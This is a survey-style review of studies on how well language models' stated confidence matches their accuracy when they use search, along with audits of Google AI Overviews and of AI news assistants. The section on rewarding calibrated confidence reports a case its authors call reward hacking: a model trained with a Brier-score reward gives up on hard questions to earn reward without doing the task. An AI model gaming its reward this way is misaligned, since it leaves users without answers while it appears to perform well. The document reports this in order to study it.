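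They attribute the difference to feedback. When a program fails, the tool returns an error message, which the model can use to detect the failure. A search engine nearly always returns results, whether or not they answer the question. The model may then treat the search itself as sufficient checking and mistake words shared by the passage and the question for evidence.

This explanation fits Jia and Liang's finding about readers and shared words, but the experiment did not test it directly. For example, it did not compare the model's confidence after good and bad search results. It also used different questions and training methods for the two tools. On Natural Questions, training raised confidence more (by 0.047) than the search tool itself did (by 0.022), so part of the effect may come from rewarding right answers without penalising false confidence. But training with the code tool lowered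 confidence in wrong answers, so training a model to use a tool does not always raise false confidence.

The results also don't show that search worsened calibration overall. A rough comparison suggests that search narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on Natural Questions and left it about the same on HotpotQA. Without search, the model's confidence on Natural Questions exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points, if its average confidence on the whole dataset was close to the 0.879 it had on these wrong answers. After the model was trained to search, its ECE was 52.8 points. On HotpotQA, the same method gives an estimated gap of 67 points without search, and the ECE after training was 69.9.

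### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Search training normally pays the same for a right answer whatever confidence the model states. Xuan and colleagues changed the reward to include the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = y - \lambda\,(q - y)^2$$

The constant *λ* sets how much calibration matters. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its average reward is highest when it states a confidence of exactly *p*, and that reward is

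$$p - \lambda\,p\,(1-p)$$

With *λ* = 1, this simplifies to *p*². On a hard question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gains almost nothing by trying. With *λ* = 1/3, the honest attempt earns 0.07 on average.

The researchers also designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

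$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now scores at least 1, even with zero confidence, and a wrong answer scores at most 0. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions for three models that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | Ordinary reward | Brier, *λ* = 1 | Brier, *λ* = 1/3 | Separated reward |
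|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 44.5%, 0.307 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 67.7%, 0.281 | 69.3%, 0.238 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 44.2%, 0.274 | 45.5%, 0.272 |

With *λ* = 1, the smallest model had a low ECE of 0.091 but lost nearly half its correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model avoided this loss on Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that it had not trained on. Xuan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task.

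After this training, the smallest model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than under the ordinary reward, with an area under the ROC curve of 94.1% compared with 60.0%. The model would produce this pattern if it reported zero confidence on questions it had learned not to answer. If a search engine treats a missing answer as harmless, the result is less bad than the accuracy suggests, but the engine would still have far fewer right answers to show.

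The separated reward kept accuracy at or near its original level and cut the ECE by a third or more. When *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> both equal *β*, this reward is the Brier reward with *λ* = *β*/(1 + *β*), multiplied by 1 + *β*. Setting *β* to 0.5 therefore gives the *λ* = 1/3 reward times 1.5, which may be why the last two columns are so similar. If the two weights differ, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, with *β*<sub>2</sub> twice as large as *β*<sub>1</sub>, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 33%.

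Xuan and colleagues also compared these rewards with temperature scaling, which cut the smallest model's ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500. They set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to held-out questions, so the comparison does not show how well temperature scaling would work with a fitted value.

A model with an expected calibration error (ECE) near 0.3 is still often overconfident. Better search can also reduce overconfidence because the model gives fewer wrong answers. On SimpleQA-verified, replacing the old copy of Wikipedia with live web results raised the smallest model's accuracy from 34.8% to 76.2% under the ordinary reward. The separated reward gave the same accuracy and reportedly still improved calibration.

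### Adding passages to a good one

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). The table averages the results over four sets of questions and the three possible positions of the good passage. "Area" means the area under the ROC curve.

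| Passages | ECE, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Area, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good passage alone | 0.093 | 68.4% | 0.108 | 65.3% |
| With two irrelevant | 0.163 | 54.9% | 0.121 | 60.6% |
| With two related | 0.142 | 58.0% | 0.131 | 59.8% |
| With two contradictory | 0.492 | 50.4% | 0.491 | 49.4% |

Contradictory passages raised the ECE about fivefold, a much larger change than the increases of 31.6% and 35.1% that the paper's text gives for two of the datasets. The models made more mistakes, but their average confidence stayed about the same as with the good passage alone. Chen, Zhang and Choi found the same with FiD in 2022. The test is severe because two false passages outnumber the true one, and the text may give no sign of which to believe. A person might also choose wrongly, but could notice the disagreement and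 report less confidence.

Irrelevant and related passages raised the ECE much less. Average confidence rose slightly when they were present, though they added no evidence. They also made confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for a system that withholds doubtful answers.

Liu and colleagues also removed the good passage in tests of Llama. With only irrelevant passages, the ECE was 0.273, but the area under the ROC curve was 73.8%, higher than with the good passage alone. Perhaps the model ignored the plainly useless text and answered from memory, and its confidence partly reflected how reliable that memory was. With only contradictory passages, the ECE was 0.777 and the area was 41.6%, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

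Real search results gave a more favourable picture of retrieval. The researchers compared models that answered from memory with the same models given three Wikipedia passages from BM25 or from Contriever, a learned retriever. These are the average ECEs over the four datasets:

| Model | No passages | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
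| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

Retrieval lowered the average expected calibration error for every model with both retrievers. Among the datasets, the exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where calibration usually got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that related passages help a model access its stored knowledge and detect gaps in it. A simpler possibility is that retrieval made more of the models' answers correct while their confidence stayed very high.

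These models were still badly calibrated, and their calibration was much worse than when they were given a passage guaranteed to be good. Noisy search results can therefore leave a model worse calibrated than clean evidence would, even when searching is better than not searching.

### Training models to judge the passages

Liu and colleagues then trained the four models to follow three rules: set aside passages that contradict each other and answer from memory, ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory when no passage helps. To make training examples, each model wrote 16 responses to each question. The researchers kept responses in which the model judged every passage correctly and followed the rules, then chose the one whose confidence best matched whether its answer was right. This left about 2,000 examples per model.

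With passages from BM25, training lowered the models' average ECEs by 0.12 to 0.21, but they remained between 0.249 and 0.380. Training on the same answers and confidences without the written reasoning worked less well, and for the two DeepSeek models it left calibration worse than no training did. On the constructed passages, accuracy rose by one or two points for three models and fell by about five for Llama.

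One question was about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. A correct passage gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama identified the conflict but still answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it answered "Xenon Prime", which was in none of the passages, with 10% confidence. The new answer was also wrong, but a system with a sensible confidence threshold would not have shown it.

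The rule on contradictions has a drawback for rare and recent facts, which a model is least likely to recall correctly. When an old page and a new page disagree, the new one may be right and the model's memory may match the old one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose caution over trying to find the correct source. Their models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models in commercial search.

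### Commercial models with built-in search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested larger models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools. The current version reports tests from August 2026. Its main set has 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended, such as who held a post in a given year. Each model answered each question once without search and once with up to two searches, and stated its confidence from 0 to 1 each time.

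The paper concludes that search raised accuracy but made all four models systematically overconfident. Its figures support the first claim, but they don't fit the second. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

The inequality holds because confidence cannot exceed 1. A model that is right 84.6% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.154 from overconfidence alone, even if its confidence is always 1. The last column below gives this limit for each model with search.

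| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | ECE, no search | ECE, search | Limit for overconfidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.132 |

The accuracy and calibration figures cover the same 783 questions, so differences in the questions cannot explain the conflict. All four ECEs exceed the limit, though Haiku's is over by less than a point. For GPT-5-mini, at least 0.116 of the calibration error would have to come from underconfident answers.

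The Brier scores imply even more underconfidence. Sonnet's score with search was 0.41. Wrong answers made up 13.2% of its total, and each can add at most 1 before averaging, so they account for no more than 0.132 of the score. Right answers must account for at least the other 0.278, which is what they would contribute if Sonnet had given each one a confidence of about 0.43. If the published figures are correct, search led Sonnet to give low confidence to many of its right answers.

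An error in the figures seems at least as likely. GPT-5's accuracy with search implies about 73 wrong answers, but another table in the paper lists 131 among the questions for which the model searched. Even 131 errors would give an error rate of only about 20%, too low for overconfidence alone to produce an ECE of 0.27. The corresponding table for GPT-5-mini also lists more errors than its accuracy implies.

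The test is therefore good evidence that search helps these models find right answers, with gains of 14 to 33 points, but not that it makes them overconfident. The original answers and confidences could settle the question, because they would show whether confidence was too high or too low in each bin.

### Choosing what to search for

Kale also examined why searches ended in wrong answers. For each model, two annotators sorted a sample of 150 errors on the main set by cause. They attributed 50% to 60% of the errors to the search query, 23% to 40% to the sources it returned, and only 11% to 17% to the model's failure to use adequate evidence.

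When asked who led the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and named a different leader. When asked for the president of Mozambique in 1996, it used an adequate search query but relied on a 1975 article. It also misread a page when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, answering "Tokyo" although the page also listed Paris in 2024.

A language model that chooses its own search query can choose a bad one, retrieve a poor passage and be misled by it. Its confidence therefore needs to reflect the chance that it searched for the wrong thing. Dhuliawala and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 for including the retriever's confidence.

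The 288 questions in Kale's second set were about recent changes and required a search. The models searched for 88% to 94% of them, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 71%. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91% when a fixed procedure sent a query to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The two setups used different search engines, so the model's choice of query may explain only part of the gap.

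The number of searches may help predict whether an answer is wrong. On the main set, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 78% of questions after one search and 35% after two. Kale suggests that unnecessary searching can harm accuracy, but a model is also more likely to search again when a question is hard. Either way, a system could lower its confidence after a second search.

### Judging experts' confidence in climate claims

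A result in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) seems to favour search much more strongly. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in judging confidence in climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 45.0% to 88.3%.

The researchers took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often label a finding with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the label and asked the model to predict it. This did not test whether the model could judge its own answers, so a model that always expressed complete certainty in its predictions could still do well.

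The IPCC reports are public, so a search for the sentence could return the original with its label, and the model would only need to copy the label. Lacombe and colleagues did not report how often this happened. Their result shows that search can supply information the model lacks, which is consistent with the accuracy gains in the other studies, but it does not show whether a model can detect a failed search.

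The experiments without search are more relevant to whether a model could correct its confidence by thinking longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by 21.3% when it could use up to 384 tokens to reason, compared with 6% when it did not reason. A small amount of reasoning improved accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. These results also concern experts' labels, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

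### Agents and frontier models in 2026

Longer tasks give clearer evidence of overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which includes tests on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, asked agents for their confidence at each step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77.1%, but only 30.8% of attempts eventually succeeded. By the last step, confidence had fallen to 65.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.342.

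That ECE equals average confidence minus the success rate, which is possible only if no bin has confidence below its accuracy. The whole error is therefore overconfidence, unlike in Kale's figures. The agents had become more cautious by the end but were still far too confident.

Confidence scores can be useful even when they are too high. According to Liu and colleagues, BrowseComp also used confidence to choose among several attempts at the same question. This only requires that right attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

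In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies in a setting closer to office work than to web search. The models used search commands and Python to answer 41 invented questions about finance and insurance, three times each. They had either only the relevant files or a full folder with many irrelevant ones. If a model used up its search budget, the system made it answer with what it had found. The last two columns cover the full folder. "Wrong by choice" is the share of all answers that were wrong and that the model gave before using up its budget.

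| Model | Accuracy, relevant files | Accuracy, full folder | Wrong by choice | Answers after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 5.7% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 25.2% | 3% |

Every model did worse with the full folder, but they failed differently. GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 often searched until they reached the limit. GPT-5.6-sol's answers were 44% accurate when it had reached the limit and 88% accurate otherwise, while Fable 5's were 72% and 87% accurate. Withholding all answers given after the limit was reached would result in 80% coverage and about 12% risk for GPT-5.6-sol, and about 45% coverage and 13% risk for Fable 5. This rule would not help Gemini-3.1-Pro, which never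 reached the limit and was wrong on almost a third of the questions.

Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so their search behaviour may be a better sign of whether an answer is correct than their stated confidence. However, the test had only 41 questions, and an audit found faults in two of them. Some of the paper's conclusions also depended on how strictly the program graded answers.

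The same paper also tested models on a simpler reading task, answering questions about charts without searching. Not every model was overconfident. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% but got 84.3% right. GPT-5.6-sol was close to calibrated on average, with 97.9% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy, and three other models also had confidence below their accuracy. Most of the questions were easy for these models, which limits how overconfident they could be.

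*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found similar variation among 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, unlike in the climate study. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and several did worse than a calibrated guesser.

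## Wrong direct answers in public search services

Outsiders cannot see the confidence that a commercial search service computes for its answers, only whether it shows an answer and how it words it. If the threshold for showing an answer is 0.7, answers with confidences of 0.71 and 0.99 both appear above the links and look the same to the user.

Google now puts AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, at the top of many result pages. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI responses may include mistakes. According to The Decoder, the same notice appears under every overview, so it does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

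Many users may never reach a source that would correct a wrong answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. That doesn't show how many wrong answers people believed, since a correct overview can also make a click unnecessary. Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for wrong answers, and *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports one such ruling.

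### Featured snippets

Google introduced featured snippets in January 2014. A snippet is a passage from a web page that Google displays in a box above the other results, much like the output of an extractive reader. In a 2018 post, Google explained several faulty snippets, including claims that women are evil and that Barack Obama was planning a coup. Google said it had given too little weight to the authority of its sources for "such rare and fringe queries". The errors came from bad sources, so a perfect reader would have copied the same claims.

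For the query "How did the Romans tell time at night", Google's snippet suggested sundials. Many pages discuss how the Romans told the time, but few discuss how they did it at night. The system's confidence was too low to answer the exact question, so it showed the answer to a more common one. It neither withheld this answer nor flagged the uncertainty to the user. The source was good and explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, but the system displayed the wrong part of it. Google was considering a label above such snippets to show which question they answered.

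Google found that the queries "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" returned contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the query. Each snippet could accurately reflect its page, but a user who saw only one would not know about the other.

In August 2022 Google announced changes to how its search engine handles questions with a false premise. The query "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had returned the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. The system had read an accurate source correctly, but its answer seemed to confirm that Snoopy was the assassin. After training its systems to detect such questions, Google showed 40% fewer snippets for them. It did not report how many snippets it wrongly withheld from valid questions.

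The same update added a check that compares the words a snippet highlights with other high-quality pages to see whether they agree. This should catch a single bad page on a popular subject, but it is less useful for a rare query that few good pages cover. Google also extended a notice that warns users when its systems lack high confidence in the overall quality of the results. Unlike the standing notice on AI Overviews, this one depends on the system's confidence, but it applies to the whole page of results rather than to a particular answer.

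Google's 2018 post cites a test in which an outside firm, Stone Temple, found snippets and related formats to be 97.4% accurate. The post does not describe the questions, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones.

### AI Overviews in May 2024

Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared examples of absurd answers. The best known was a response to the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's blog post about these errors, *AI Overviews*, explains that practically no one had searched for this before. Google calls a subject like this, with little good content on the web, a data void. The overview relied on one of the few pages that addressed the question, a satirical piece that a maker of geological software had republished on its website.

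The error about eating rocks had two causes: the question falsely assumed that people should eat rocks, and the source was bad. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza also came from a bad source, a discussion forum, but the question had no false premise. Google says its overviews misinterpreted the language of a page in "a small number of cases", but gives no example or count.

Google argues that its overviews generally don't make things up, because they show only information that top web results support. But a summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, as the rocks answer was. Google also reported that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests, but it published no figures from them. In its post, Google said that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview led to a violation of its content policies, but this figure covers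 harmful or obscene material and is not an error rate.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-generated content, and stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had been less helpful. None of the changes listed in the post shows users how confident the system is in an answer it displays.

People can also plant bad sources. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, describes how a BBC journalist published false information in a blog post and found Google repeating it the next day.

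### Tests of news answers

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the results. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They checked all 1,600 responses by hand. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

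Overall, the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites, so the researchers did not expect every answer to be right, but they expected a tool to decline or express doubt when it could not find the article.

ChatGPT identified 134 of the 200 articles wrongly, expressed doubt in 15 responses and never declined. Suppose a user had ignored every response in which it expressed doubt. Even if all 15 were wrong, the remaining answers would have had a risk of

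$$\frac{134-15}{200-15} \approx 64\%$$

compared with 67% for all 200, so the hedging was almost useless as a warning. Copilot declined more often than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked it. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they tended to answer definitively instead of declining.

Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, and the researchers ran each query only once. A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used real questions from audiences. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 responses.

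At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the responses. That figure covers more than factual errors. The largest category, at 31%, was poor sourcing, and a response can state a fact correctly while citing the wrong page. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of responses, with little difference among the four assistants. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. They also have an interest in how assistants treat that material.

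The wrong answers had several causes:

- **Outdated source:** Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.
- **Misread source:** Gemini described US tariffs as applying to goods that included "fentanyl-related items". The page it cited explained that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
- **True premise rejected:** Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days.

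The last error was to challenge a true premise, the reverse of the error Google tried to fix in 2022. A system that challenges more premises will also challenge some true ones, and it can do so just as confidently.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 common and local questions. The EBU criticises their confident tone and gives examples, but the study did not count how many responses expressed doubt.

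The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own samples, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Refusals fell from 13 to one. The assistants therefore became somewhat more accurate while refusing less often, even though the first test used paid versions of three of them and the second used free ones. The samples were small, with 362 responses in the first test and 237 in the second.

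### AI Overviews in 2026

Three newer studies tested Google's overviews on very different questions. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi searched Google for the more than 4,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA. A language model judged the answers, and people checked a small sample of its judgements. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

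Support for the answers got worse over the same period. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the cited sources did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. In one error, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website but said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, apparently misreading a good source. In another, it gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, and its sources either conflicted or did not support the date.

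The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports that Google told the *Times* the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of the test are within about 3% of their SimpleQA scores.

Xu and colleagues instead used ordinary searches, entering 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They used a language model to break the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a cited page said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

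Oumi found that sources failed to support a third of claims, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be because Oumi compared claims with the fragments of pages that Google had marked as its sources, while Xu and colleagues used the full text. Xu and colleagues' figure is itself probably too high, because they could not check social media sources and live weather figures had often changed by the time they saved the page. A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false, as the rocks answer showed.

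Xu and colleagues also recorded when Google showed no overview. Google says it shows overviews where it has high confidence in their quality, which amounts to selective prediction with a hidden threshold. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Across 19 subject categories, how often overviews appeared was not significantly related to how well sources supported them. Only 7.5% of politics queries had overviews, yet sources supported 93.7% of the claims in them. Google may have selected well, or it may have withheld overviews because the subject was sensitive and not because it doubted the answers.

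The results for health questions were much less favourable. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems handle health conversations. For each question, physicians had listed what a good response should include and avoid. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so Google's threshold for showing one excluded almost none of them.

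For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians' list named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. For example, a response might recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. This implies that at least 13% of all the overviews contained a claim the physicians had listed as one to avoid. A general check for factual errors was much more lenient, and 93.4% of the overviews it covered passed. Measured error rates therefore depend heavily on how precisely graders know what to look for.

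Citations were a poor guide to an overview's accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an overview was and how well the cited pages supported it, and overviews without citations scored about the same as the rest. Overviews lacked citations more often for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though this difference was smaller among short questions. More direct warnings may be rare. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11% of overviews and 7% of featured snippets.

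### From a sample to all searches

The five main audits differed in whether they recorded withheld answers and expressions of doubt as well as mistakes.

| Audit | Questions | Missing or declined answers | Expressions of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Excerpts from news articles | Recorded | Counted for ChatGPT |
| EBU | News questions from audiences | Recorded | Examples only |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Not measured; it repeated the search | Not reported |
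| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Recorded | Not reported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions written to test AI | Recorded | Part of the accuracy score |

None of these samples represents all searches. Several news reports still multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, so the estimate assumes that nearly every search produces an overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, as they did for trending queries, an error rate of 9% would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This lower figure also assumes ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions.

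The samples are also poorly suited to measuring errors on rare queries. Trending searches are by definition popular, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may under-represent the long tail. Testing a service on difficult questions can reveal failures but can't measure how often users encounter them. A search company could measure this by checking the answers to a random sample of queries from its own logs, and could compare the results with the confidence scores its system computed, but outside auditors have neither the logs nor the scores.

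### Imperfect answers that help

Counts of wrong answers can also overstate their harm. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a BERT reader in *Beyond Accurate Answers*. Amazon researchers had added the reader to the internal search engine of a large technology company. The engine covered 15.7 million documents and displayed an answer only when the reader's confidence passed a threshold. During ten weeks in 2021, it showed answers for 380,000 of 5.7 million queries, or 7%.

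The researchers examined 600 pairs of queries and answers and interviewed five users. They found that many answers were neither perfect nor irrelevant, and called these contingency answers. One employee asked whether dogs were allowed in an office building, and the reading model answered "no dogs are permitted". This answer would count as correct in a standard test, but it came from a five-year-old newsletter, so users still had to check it. Another employee searched for an error message, and the model returned part of the message itself. That answer was useless, but it came from a page of technical questions and answers about the same error.

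Contingency answers can help people find the right document. Only 48% of the answers came from documents among the top ten ordinary results, so the rest drew attention to pages that users might have missed. One person said a figure for a model's accuracy stood out because it was a plain number and looked more relevant than the other results. Under Su and colleagues' definition of risk, a wrong span would be an error even if its source solved the user's problem.

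The study also examined answers that had passed a confidence threshold in a working system. Irrelevant answers made up 36.5% of the sample in which users had clicked through to the answer's source, and 49.5% of the sample in which they had not. Weighting these rates by each group's share of displayed answers (22.3% and 77.7%) suggests that about 47% of all displayed answers were irrelevant, even though the system had answered only 7% of queries.

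Zhou and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and five interviews cannot show how often imperfect answers help. Most of the queries came from software developers, who could open the source and judge it. An imperfect answer doesn't help someone who reads a wrong dose in a health summary and doesn't open the source.
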